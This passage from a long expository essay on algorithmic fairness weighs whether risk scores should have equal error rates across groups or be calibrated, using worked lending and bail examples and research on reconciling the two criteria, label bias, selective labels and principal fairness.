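2. If an inequality gives members of a group no such reason, they cannot complain on the basis of it that the procedure is unfair.
3. If no member can complain of an inequality, it is not enough to make the procedure unfair to them.
4. So unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

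Defenders of balance will probably reject the first premise. Long puts Filbert's risk of error at 20% in either section, which is the chance that a B is wrong, but Filbert is asking about the chance that someone who deserves an A gets a B. Long considers the first figure the right one because the teacher doesn't know who deserves an A. Yet her grades are not equally reliable in every respect, since her As are right for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 and for only 6 of 10 in section 2. Filbert's complaint is weak because we assume his paper would have received the same grade in either section, whatever the percentages.

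This assumption is easy to accept for sections of a course, but harder to accept for races. A black defendant who imagines having been white may imagine fewer encounters with the police, a shorter record and therefore a lower score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that heavy police supervision is part of what it is to be black in America, so one cannot change a person's race and hold everything else fixed. Long could answer that the defendant's complaint is then about policing, not about how the court uses the score.

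Long's second argument is that unequal false positive rates can't be unfair in themselves, because if they were, there would always be some reason of fairness to move the cut-offs until the rates matched. Suppose a county gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants would have the higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates, the county would have to make it harder for them to get the money than for equally risky white defendants. Long thinks fairness gives the county no reason at all to do this. A defender of balance can agree and still object to unequal rates where a false positive means jail, but then has to explain why the inequality is unfair there and not in the cash case.

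Long suspects that equal false positive rates appeal to us because they resemble a fair lottery. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip that has 120 places. The men and women should all have the same 20% chance of being left out. But a court does not know which defendants are harmless, so it cannot hold a lottery among them.

He does think that fairness requires calibration once the cut-offs are right, because a miscalibrated score in effect gives each group its own cut-off. He adds that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Jailing a large share of a community's harmless members may do more damage per person than jailing a few, which would be a reason for a higher cut-off for that community.

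### Coins and rooms

Hedden extends the criticism to almost every statistical criterion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines that everyone receives a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms at random. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads for scores above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

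| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share who get heads, if predicted heads | 75% | 60% |
| Share who get tails, if predicted tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

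The predictor violates all eight criteria, as well as two that compare ratios between the rooms. The ratio of false positive to false negative rates is 3 in one room and 1 in the other, and the ratio of predicted to actual heads is 1.2 in one and 1 in the other. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups. Yet it takes no account of rooms, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair, and one fair predictor that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require that criterion. The example counts against Northpointe as well as ProPublica, because the predictor also violates predictive parity.

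The coin example is consistent with the claim that fairness requires calibration but does not prove it. Hedden argues that without calibration, the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the example is unlike most predictions about people. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper, we can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but we can almost never get that much data about one person. A risk model has to predict what a defendant will do from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that equal error rates might still be necessary for predictions of this kind.

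This leaves the question open, but it gives no reason to think that equal error rates are necessary. In Hedden's second version of the example, the scores predict something like reoffending or default, and people again go to rooms at random. The scores need not come from one person's data. Error rates can still differ between the rooms, and it is still hard to see how anyone has been treated unfairly because of their room.

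The analogy between rooms and races is more open to doubt. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences both people's features and their behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone hold that past injustice can give us reasons to care about unequal performance, and that these reasons would not apply in every possible world. If they are right, fairness could require equal error rates between races but not between rooms. Hedden's example refutes the claim that fairness requires equal error rates between groups of every kind, but defenders of balance can limit their claim to groups that matter socially, as the principle of fair equality of chances does.

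Hedden allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. He also expects that real groups with equal base rates usually have similar spreads of risk, unlike his two rooms. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes more generally that whether fairness requires calibration or equal error rates depends on the context, so no single example can settle the question for every case.

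### What calibrated scores can hide

Calibration does not guarantee that decisions are fair. Suppose a bank wants to refuse black applicants, most of whom live in neighborhoods with high default rates. It can score everyone by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighborhood default equally often, these scores are calibrated by race. But the bank still turns away many black applicants who would repay. American lenders used to do this, and the practice, called redlining, is now illegal.

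A court could discriminate in a similar way by ignoring information about the group it favors. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. It uses black defendants' records to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the court never detains a white defendant. If a fifth of black defendants are in the top category, the court detains 15% of the black defendants who would not reoffend and none of the white ones. An auditor who compared error rates would notice this gap. But the error rates would be the same if the white defendants' records revealed nothing about their risk, so the auditor would also have to examine what information the court ignored.

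A scale with few labels can also hide a double standard. In the table of two groups above, a "high risk" label would mean a 90% risk in the first group and a 60% risk in the second. When a tool has only two labels, its makers may be able to make each label equally reliable in both groups by using a different cut-off for each group. A judge who sees only the labels would not know that equally risky people had received different ones.

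In the extreme case, a tool gives everyone their group's base rate as a score. These scores are calibrated, but Stewart (2022) points out in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that an innocent person in the group with the higher base rate could reasonably complain about getting a higher score than a guilty person in the other group.

Everyone also belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race, but women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5. Stewart proves that removing bias under one way of grouping people can make bias impossible to remove under another. Hu, in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), concludes that calibration within a chosen pair of groups does not ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone in them, which was supposed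 to be calibration's main advantage over rival criteria.

These objections weaken Hedden's view more than the case for a single cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard calibration as a by-product of accurate prediction, and the bank and the court in these examples both discarded information that would have made their predictions more accurate. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes measuring how far a rule departs from the ideal by comparing its decisions with those that a single cut-off on each person's true probability would produce. But auditors cannot observe these probabilities, which also depend on the features one takes into account. The second group in the earlier table may consist of people whose behavior is hard to predict, or the court may never have collected the records that would tell them apart. Long therefore separately requires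 accuracy, since people can object to a calibrated score that exposes them to more risk of error than necessary.

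## The case that balance and calibration can be reconciled

Someone who finds the arguments for balance and for calibration equally convincing may look for a procedure that satisfies both. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no imperfect score can do so when base rates differ. But a court or bank can apply the two criteria to different things, settle for approximate versions, replace them with similar criteria that do not conflict, or try to make the base rates equal. Researchers have worked out all of these strategies, and most of them move the inequality somewhere else.

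### Calibrated scores, balanced decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, require calibration only of the score, and balance only of the decisions made by applying one cut-off to it. The theorem concerns a single output, so it does not forbid this. The bank that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups can meet both requirements. Its calibrated scores are 0.857 and 0.273 in the first group and 0.632 and 0.097 in the second, so a lender who sees only the scores and approves everyone above 0.5 will reproduce the balanced rule and have no reason to look at anyone's group.

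A balanced rule can come from calibrated scores and a cut-off c if and only if, in every group, at least a share c of approved applicants would repay and less than a share c of refused applicants would. Both conditions are necessary because, with calibrated scores, the share who would repay equals the average score, which is at least c for approved applicants and less than c for refused ones. They are sufficient because the bank can always use two scores per group, as above. The bank's rule therefore works with any cut-off above 27.3% and up to 63.2%.

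A balanced rule can meet these conditions only if the bank knows enough about its applicants. Suppose the cut-off is 50%. In the second group, where 30 applicants would repay and 70 would not, at least half of the approved applicants must repay, so 30·TPR ≥ 70·FPR. In the first group, repayers must make up less than half of the refused applicants, so 60·(1 − TPR) < 40·(1 − FPR). The two limits meet at a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 46.7%. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that, for a cut-off between the two base rates, suitable scores exist exactly when the decision maker can do better than this point in both groups. The bank can do so because it approves 80% of repayers at that false positive rate. If it knew only who had a long credit history, it could approve just 40% of the repayers in the second group, and no suitable scores would exist.

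When the cut-off is above both groups' base rates, calibrated scores that give balanced decisions always exist, but they may be useless. For example, the bank could score everyone at their group's base rate, 0.6 or 0.3. A lender with a cut-off of 0.75 would then refuse everybody, which satisfies balance.

When useful solutions exist, the method first finds the balanced error rates that minimize the decision maker's loss. It then looks for calibrated scores that produce those rates and are as close as possible to the original scores. This requires moving some people to a different score at random. Using a cut-off of 54% on the Broward County data, Reich and Vijaykumar eliminated the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated.

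They also used a US census survey of about 26,000 adults to simulate a lender predicting who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The groups were people with and without education beyond high school. The lender counted making a bad loan as ten times as costly as refusing a good one. Here they equalized only true positive rates.

| Scores | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more / less educated | False positive rate, more / less educated |
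|---|---|---|---|
| All features, most accurate | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
| All features, calibrated with equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Without sensitive features, most accurate | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

Equalizing true positive rates raised the lender's loss by 3%, and keeping the scores calibrated as well did not raise it further. The adjusted scores also worked better than the common practice of leaving out sensitive features, both for the lender and for reliable payers in each group. But that comparison favors the adjusted scores, because the model without sensitive features used only about 800 hand-picked features out of some 2,000. Much of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

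This strategy reconciles equal error rates with calibrated scores, but it does not settle the dispute over COMPAS. Northpointe's defense was that its labels were about equally reliable for both races, and Reich and Vijaykumar accept that balanced labels cannot be equally reliable. A judge or lender who uses the full score instead of the cut-off will still treat people with the same outcome differently, because the average scores remain unbalanced. Defenders of a single threshold can also object that everyone faces the same cut-off only because the scores leave out information that would have led the lender to decide differently.

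### Withholding scores at random

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, ask how much average-score balance is possible when scores remain calibrated. They measure two errors in each group: the average score of people with the negative outcome, and 1 minus the average score of people with the positive outcome. A decision maker may equalize either error across groups, or a weighted sum of the two.

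In a group with base rate p, calibration means that p times the shortfall equals (1 − p) times the average score of people with the negative outcome. The two errors therefore rise and fall together. To equalize the chosen error, the method worsens the scores of the group where it is smaller, by picking some members at random and giving them the group's base rate in place of their own score. The scores stay calibrated. If E₁ is the larger error, E₂ the smaller one, and E₀ what the smaller one would become if everyone in that group got the base rate, then

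share withheld = (E₁ − E₂) / (E₀ − E₂)

If E₁ is greater than E₀, even withholding every score is not enough, as happens with the bank. Its repayers' average score falls short of 1 by 0.26 in the first group and 0.48 in the second, but giving everyone in the first group the base rate would raise that group's shortfall only to 0.40. People who would not repay have an average score of 0.39 in the first group and 0.20 in the second, and giving everyone in the second group its base rate would raise the 0.20 only to 0.30. The bank can therefore equalize only some combination of the two errors. Their plain sum is 0.65 in the first group and 0.68 in the second, so the bank could equalize it by withholding the scores of about 8.5% of the first group, though this would not give anyone in the second group a better score.

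If the original scores are the best available, no calibrated scores can meet the chosen condition with fewer errors than this method produces. Equalizing two different weighted sums at once would require perfect prediction. Pleiss and colleagues themselves find the method unsatisfactory, because it makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and chooses by lottery whose predictions get worse. They suggest it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

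Their experiments support the same conclusion. On the Adult income data, equalizing the shortfall for men and women widened the gap in the other error. On records of 906 heart patients, the method did little harm, but only because the weighted errors of middle-aged and older patients were already nearly equal. On COMPAS, it could not equalize the average scores of black and white defendants who did not reoffend. Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded on COMPAS because they required only equal error rates at one cut-off and let the average scores differ.

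An alternative to the lottery, called *active fairness*, is to vary how much information the decision maker collects about people. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), each group has its own budget for collecting information. For the same total amount of information, both groups had substantially lower error rates than under random withholding. This suggests spending money on better information before discarding any, though it doesn't refute the optimality result, which takes the best available scores as given.

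### How much a small tolerance helps

Few auditors insist on exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that with small tolerances, the conflict often disappears in practice. One of their results gives the share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates at which two groups can have both rates, and overall accuracy, within γ of each other:

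4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

where d is the difference in base rates. With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 30 points apart, the share is 56%. But equal accuracy never conflicted with balance in the way calibration does. The bank's balanced rule is right about exactly 80% of each group, with no tolerance at all.

The relevant conflict is with predictive parity. Bell and colleagues had no formula for it, so they counted solutions on a grid of whole percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, raising the tolerance from zero to 10 points increased the number of solutions from 3,640 to 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, solutions were plentiful when base rates differed by less than 20 points. The count shows which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible, but not whether anyone can predict well enough to achieve them.

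They then used real data from Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese school grades, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes records and American census surveys. These gave 32 combinations of a prediction task and a protected attribute. For each, an optimizer searched for a set of people to select such that false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values all matched across groups, meaning that the ratio between groups lay between 0.8 and 1.2. A tolerance in percentage points would have been too lenient for small rates, since it would treat false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% as equal. The selected set also had to be as reliable as an unconstrained one, in which 70% of the people selected had the positive outcome.

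The search succeeded for at least one selection size in 29 of the 32 cases, and for every size in 15. But in 12 of those 15, the base rates differed by less than 5 points, so there was little conflict to resolve. In the three cases where it failed at every size, the highest base rate was more than twice the lowest.

The test was easier to pass when few people were selected, but this may partly be because it compares the ratio of false negative rates. If a bank approves 5% of repayers in one group and 15% in another, the false negative rates are 95% and 85%. Their ratio is 1.12, which passes, although repayers in the second group are three times as likely to get a loan.

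The optimizer also had access to everyone's true outcome when it chose whom to select, which a real lender does not. The experiment therefore shows that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model can find them. Their results weaken the claim that small differences in base rates force a stark choice, but are much less useful to a court whose groups' base rates differ as much as the bank's do.

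### Mixing the criteria

If no score can satisfy every criterion, a decision maker might still choose how much to violate each one. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) does this during training by penalizing the larger of the calibration and balance violations. In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) instead adjust existing scores. Their approach is inspired by the law, where courts often weigh conflicting rights against each other and partly fulfill each one.

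Their method builds three versions of each group's scores from past data. The first replaces each score with the share of people with that score who had the positive outcome, which makes it calibrated. The second gives people with the negative outcome the same score distribution in both groups, and the third does the same for people with the positive outcome. The user gives the three versions weights that add up to 1, and the method finds the distribution with the smallest weighted distance from them. It measures distance by optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest average squared change in scores.

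In a simulation with 100,000 people, the original model greatly overrated one group and underrated the other, with false positive rates of 86.9% and zero. Giving all three criteria equal weight changed these rates to 56.0% and 5.7% and raised accuracy from 85.2% to 88.3%. Most of the improvement came from correcting the original model's poor calibration, since calibration alone also lowered the overrated group's false positive rate to 56.0% and raised accuracy slightly more.

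In theory, putting all the weight on one criterion satisfies it exactly. But when Zehlike and colleagues put it all on people with the negative outcome, the false positive rates were still 39.2% and 1.6%. This is probably because a new applicant's outcome is unknown, so the method has to adjust the scores of everyone in the group. On COMPAS, the changes were negligible, and only people with a score of 5, at the cut-off, moved between low and high risk. The paper recommends abandoning the tool rather than adjusting it.

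The weights make the compromise explicit, but they do not determine how much miscalibration a court should accept for a given reduction in imbalance. Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity still applies to any globally calibrated mixture, so a court can reduce the total only by predicting better.

### Comparing matched people

The philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes changing the criteria in *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023). He borrows matching, a technique from causal research. When medical researchers cannot assign a treatment at random, they often compare treated patients with untreated ones who resemble them. Beigang would test equalized odds and predictive parity on members of the two groups who are alike in the features relevant to the prediction. If the matched groups also have equal base rates, the two criteria no longer conflict.

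The court in the earlier example knows everyone's exact chance of reoffending and holds those above 50%. The first group has 50 people with a 60% chance and 50 with a 20% chance, while the second has 20 and 80. Matching the groups by risk leaves 20 high-risk and 50 low-risk people in each. The court holds the 20 high-risk people, of whom 12 would reoffend, so its decisions are equally reliable in both groups. It also holds 8 of the 48 matched people in each group who would not reoffend, or 17%, so both criteria are satisfied.

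The matched test keeps one attractive idea behind the original criteria, that a person's group should make no difference among people who are otherwise alike. But it drops the comparison that troubled ProPublica, which was between all the people in each group who would not reoffend. The court still detains three times as large a share of these people in the first group as in the second, and this does not count as unfair under the matched test.

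The result also depends on which features we match. If we match people on everything a rule uses, and those features predict the outcome equally well in both groups, any rule that ignores group membership will pass. A bank that judges applicants only by their neighborhood would pass if we matched on neighborhood, but could fail if we matched only on income and credit history. Defenders of balance and of calibration would then have to argue about which features may justify a difference in treatment. And if matched people from the two groups still have different base rates, balance and calibration will conflict among them too.

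### Changing what people do

The remaining strategy uses the theorem's own exception for equal base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty consider decisions that people can anticipate, such as whether a tax office will audit them. Each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, and compliance is the positive outcome. It has a personal cost c, which is negative for people who would rather comply anyway. A favorable decision is worth r more to the person than an unfavorable one, and Penn and Patty call r the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favorable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies when

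c ≤ r·(TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are below this limit. An institution can therefore change the base rate by changing the stakes.

Their construction begins by equalizing error rates. Suppose 80% of compliers and 20% of non-compliers in the first group score above a cut-off on a test, compared with 60% and 30% in the second group, where the test is less informative. In the second group, the institution decides favorably for everyone above the cut-off and 29% of those below it. In the first group, it decides favorably for 79% of those above and 43% of those below. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 50%. Few institutions would accept favorable decisions for half of all non-compliers, but the construction is meant only to prove that a solution exists.

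Next, the institution adjusts the stakes until base rates match. Suppose costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centered on 0 in the first and 1 in the second. With no stakes, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. In the proof, the institution leaves the first group's stakes at zero and raises the second group's to 1/(TPR − FPR), or about 4.7, so that 50% of the second group complies too. Both groups now have the same base rate and the same error rates, so a favorable decision is equally reliable in each, and 59% of the people who receive one have complied.

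The stakes can also be above zero for both groups. If they are 4.7 for the first group and 9.3 for the second, 84% of each group complies. But the same decision then matters about twice as much to members of the second group. The institution could create this difference with a larger reward or a heavier penalty, which the model treats as equivalent. So a tax office could satisfy both statistical criteria by imposing larger fines on the group that already finds it harder to comply.

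Penn and Patty prove that unequal stakes are unavoidable if, at every cost level, a smaller share of one group has compliance costs below that level. They are avoidable if there is some level at which the two shares are equal. In one example, costs center on 0 with a standard deviation of 2 in the first group, and on 1 with a standard deviation of 1 in the second. Equal and sufficiently high stakes then bring compliance to 84% in both groups. If the second group's costs center on −1 instead, the shares are equal only at a negative cost. Equal stakes can then equalize base rates only by rewarding people for not complying, which lowers compliance from 50% in the first group and 84% in the second to 16% in both.

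Where the curves cross at a positive cost, this strategy removes the conflict without unequal stakes or perverse incentives. None of the other strategies can do this when base rates differ greatly. But it requires a good estimate of the cost of compliance in each group, and the behavior being predicted must respond to incentives. So it cannot help with medical diagnoses or past crimes, and a lender could use it only to the extent that borrowers can choose whether to repay.

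## The case that the recorded outcome is the wrong standard

Balance compares people with the same recorded outcome, and the critics in this section worry that these are the wrong people to compare. Police never catch some offenders, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even an accurate record doesn't explain why groups differ, or what would have happened if the court or bank had decided otherwise. Some critics conclude that we should judge institutions rather than the statistics of their predictions.

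### Arrests in place of offenses

ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if the police arrested them again, but being arrested is not the same as committing a crime. Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants, 40 of whom reoffend. Police watch the first group closely and arrest all 40. In the second group they arrest only 20 of the 40, and a risk tool cannot distinguish those 20 from the 20 they miss. The table gives the number of people the tool labels high risk.

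| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, and police arrested them | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Reoffended, but police missed them | No such people | 16 of 20 |
| Did not reoffend | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| True positive rate, counting arrests | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, counting arrests | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate, counting offenses | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, counting offenses | 20% | 0% |

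An auditor using arrest data would find the tool perfectly balanced. Yet every harmless person labeled high-risk belongs to the group that the police watch more closely. In the second group, the auditor's 20% false positive rate comes entirely from counting 16 uncaught offenders as false positives.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake. If the tool labeled 80% of all reoffenders and 20% of all harmless people in both groups, it would be balanced with respect to actual reoffending. But the auditor would count 28 false positives (35%) among the second group's 80 people without an arrest, and conclude that the tool was too harsh on that group. Fixing this apparent problem could produce the tool in the table.

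*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect" and demonstrates it with models that outline objects in pictures. The experimenters corrupted the outlines they used as labels but kept the correct ones for comparison. On the CelebA face photographs, as corruption increased, the measured accuracy gap between groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. With another kind of corruption, the measured gap was 8.3 points when the true gap was 1.7.

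Biased labels also affect the rules that a model learns. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained models on data in which some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes were recorded as negative. These errors changed the group's true positive rate considerably and affected fairness more than underrepresentation of the group did. Collecting more records of the same kind therefore would not fix the problem. To correct the figures, an auditor would need to know how many offenders the police miss in each group, which arrest data alone cannot show.

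### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank observes repayment only for the loans it grants, and a court never sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing a lending algorithm only on approved applicants systematically misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that this kind of testing may overstate accuracy where it matters most, for example if people denied bail would not have reoffended.

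The problem is severe for the bank in the first example, which approved 56 applicants from one group and 38 from the other. It sees that 48 and 24 of them repay, but doesn't know whether the 44 and 62 people it refused would have repaid. If none of those people would have, its true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 52% in the first group and 28% in the second. Without further assumptions, the bank cannot tell which group has the higher rate.

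Lenders can fill the gap with guesses about the people they refused, but errors in the guesses then distort the comparison. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives the size of the distortion for each group:

measured true positive rate = real true positive rate × (share who would repay / share whom the data show as repayers)

Suppose the bank guesses correctly for the first group but assumes that 16 of the people it refused in the second would have repaid, when only 6 would. The data then include 40 repayers in that group instead of 30, and the measured approval rate among them is 24 out of 40, or 60%, instead of 80%. The rule is balanced but appears to have a 20-point gap. The bank could observe repayment instead of guessing by lending to some people it would normally refuse, though it would lose money on many of them.

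### Judging people in pairs

Some outcomes are difficult to use as a standard because someone has to judge them, as when a teacher grades an essay or a software developer estimates how much work a task needs. People can usually compare two items more easily and consistently than they can grade each one. *Comparative Separation*, published in January 2026, proposes a test for balance that uses only such comparisons.

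The test considers pairs in which one item is better and asks how often the model ranks that item higher. This rate must be the same whichever groups the better and the worse item come from. When both the outcome and the decision are yes-or-no, the model ranks a pair correctly only if it approves the better one and refuses the worse one. The rate for a pair is therefore

(true positive rate in the better one's group) × (1 − false positive rate in the worse one's group)

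With two groups there are four kinds of pair, and for the balanced bank the rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% for all four. For the bank that approved everyone with a long credit history, the rates are 48%, 64%, 24% and 32%. In general, if all four products are equal and not zero, the common factors cancel, leaving equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the pairwise test is then equivalent to balance. To detect a violation equally reliably, the pairwise test needs twice as many pairs as the ordinary test needs labeled individuals, so it saves effort only if comparing a pair takes less than half the work of labeling an individual.

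Using comparisons makes labels easier to collect but does not make them fair. A teacher who undervalues one group's essays will probably also undervalue them when comparing essays. And nobody can tell by looking at two loan applicants which will repay.

### Two lenders with the same numbers

Even complete and correct records may not show whether a violation of balance indicates discrimination. Hardt and colleagues prove this with the two lenders described earlier, one of whom adds points for group membership while the other scores applicants on wealth alone.

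Let z be 1 for one group and −1 for the other, with half of the applicants in each. The first lender observes each applicant's financial activity f, which is 1 for people who would repay and −1 for those who would not, plus random noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The odds of repayment are e^(2z) to 1, which means that 88% of the first group would repay and 12% of the second. Learning f multiplies these odds by e^(2f), so

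odds of repayment = e^(2z) × e^(2f) = e^(2(f + z))

The most accurate score is therefore f + z. The best balanced score is f alone, because financial activity is related to the group only through repayment.

For the second lender, the odds of repayment at wealth w are e^(2w) to 1 in both groups. Within each group, wealth follows a mixture of two bell curves centered on z + 1 and z − 1. The upper curve has 88% of the weight in the first group and 12% in the second. The most accurate score is w, and the best balanced score is w − z.

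Since f is the outcome plus noise, the first lender's score f + z also follows a mixture of bell curves centered on z + 1 and z − 1, with the same weights. A given score implies the same odds of repayment for both lenders. The two lenders therefore have the same joint distribution of group, score and outcome. Their balanced scores also match, because each equals the most accurate score minus z.

Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a score of 1 and therefore an 88% chance of repaying. Balance changes their scores to 0 and 2. For the first lender, this removes a bonus for belonging to the first group, so the scores reflect only each applicant's financial activity. For the second lender, it takes a point from one of two equally wealthy people and gives a point to the other. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination".

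The result limits rival criteria equally. For both lenders, the most accurate score passes a test of equal repayment rates at equal scores, and the balanced score fails it. Even an auditor who could see every feature would need to know what the features mean, since the numbers are compatible with either story. Hardt and colleagues accept this limit because outsiders often have only scores, groups and outcomes to work with. Someone who knows how lending works can often say which story is more plausible, but only by using knowledge that the statistics don't contain.

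### When the decision changes the outcome

If detaining a defendant prevents a crime, the record shows only that the defendant was detained and committed no crime. An auditor who tests for balance then counts the successful detention as a false positive.

To avoid this, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compare people by what they would do under each possible decision. Write Y(1) for whether a defendant would commit a new crime if detained, and Y(0) for whether they would do so if released. The pair of values puts every defendant in one of four strata:

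- safe people would commit no new crime either way;
- preventable people would commit one only if released;
- dangerous people would commit one either way;
- backlash people would commit one only if detained.

A court satisfies principal fairness if, within each stratum, it detains the same share of every group. In Imai and Jiang's example, the court does so for two groups of 500 people.

| Detained | Group A | Group B |
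|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 of 150 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Dangerous | 120 of 150 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| All who went on to commit a new crime | 150 of 250 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All who did not | 100 of 250 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |

The last two rows show what an auditor can observe. Among people who committed a new crime, the court detained 60% of group A and 50% of the other group, so its decisions are not balanced. The rate is higher in group A because more of these people are dangerous there, and the court detains dangerous people most often. The false positive rate is 40% in both groups, but 70 of the 100 false positives in group A are people whose crimes the court prevented.

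Coston and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative that compares people only by what they would do if released. By this measure the court is again unfair, since it detains 66% of those who would commit a crime in group A and 62% in group B. The two approaches agree if nobody can commit a crime in detention, but Imai and Jiang report that some defendants in their data did so.

Nobody ever sees both potential outcomes of one person, so estimating the strata requires assumptions. The first is monotonicity, which means that detention never causes anyone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. This rules out the backlash stratum, although the example above includes one. The second is unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded features, the court's decision is unrelated to what they would do under either decision. Researchers can then estimate what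 share of a group would commit a crime if the court detained everyone (m₁) or released everyone (m₀), by looking at similar people who received each decision. It follows that

dangerous = m₁, preventable = m₀ − m₁, safe = 1 − m₀

Suppose m₁ is 20% and m₀ is 50% in some group. Then 20% of its members are dangerous, 30% are preventable and 50% are safe. If 40% of the group were released and committed no crime, they must all be safe, so the court released four fifths of the safe people and detained the rest.

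Both assumptions are open to doubt. Someone who loses a job and a home while in jail may turn to crime because of it. Imai and Jiang therefore show how the estimates change with the ratio of backlash people to preventable people. They offer no similar analysis for unconfoundedness, which fails if judges respond to something that isn't in the file, such as how a defendant behaves in court.

If the strata are equally common in every group, a court that satisfies principal fairness also makes balanced and equally reliable decisions and detains each group at the same rate. Imai and Jiang think equally common strata are unlikely in practice, because discrimination affects people's circumstances, which affect what they do. Researchers can instead compare people with similar circumstances, but must then decide which circumstances to include. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice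 to Students?* (2025), which applies principal fairness to teachers' recommendations for secondary school, notes that this choice is not statistical. Imai and Jiang also acknowledge that their criterion can inherit historical bias. If discrimination has made one group more likely to reoffend, more of its members belong in the dangerous stratum, and the court may detain more of them.

### The decision a person deserves

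In hiring and lending data, the label is often a past decision rather than a later event. A model trained on a company's hiring decisions learns any prejudice behind them, and a test for balance that uses those decisions as labels treats them as correct. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose instead to estimate the decision each person deserved given their actions, efforts or abilities, which they call the desert decision. In their loan example, it comes from faithfully applying the bank's own scoring rule to income, debts and missed payments. They measure unfairness as the share of people whose actual decision differs from the one they deserved.

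Nobody records the decision each person deserved, so the method relies on three assumptions. First, people with the same relevant features must be equally likely to deserve approval, whatever their group. Second, prejudice must work in only one direction, so that the bank never wrongly approves members of the disadvantaged group or wrongly refuses members of the advantaged one. Third, some feature must help predict who deserves approval without affecting how often prejudice changes the decision.

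These assumptions let us recover the deserved decisions from the actual ones. Suppose the last feature is whether an applicant has missed payments, and that applicants are otherwise alike. The bank approves 60% of disadvantaged applicants without missed payments and 30% of those with them. For advantaged applicants, the rates are 90% and 70%. Prejudice reduces both approval rates in the disadvantaged group by the same factor, so applicants without missed payments must be twice as likely to deserve a loan as those with them. In the advantaged group, it reduces both refusal rates by the same factor, so applicants without missed payments must be a third as likely to deserve refusal (10% against 30%). Both conditions hold only if, in each group, 80% of applicants without missed payments and 40% of those with them deserve a loan. The bank has therefore refused a quarter of the deserving applicants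 in the disadvantaged group and approved half of the undeserving ones in the advantaged group.

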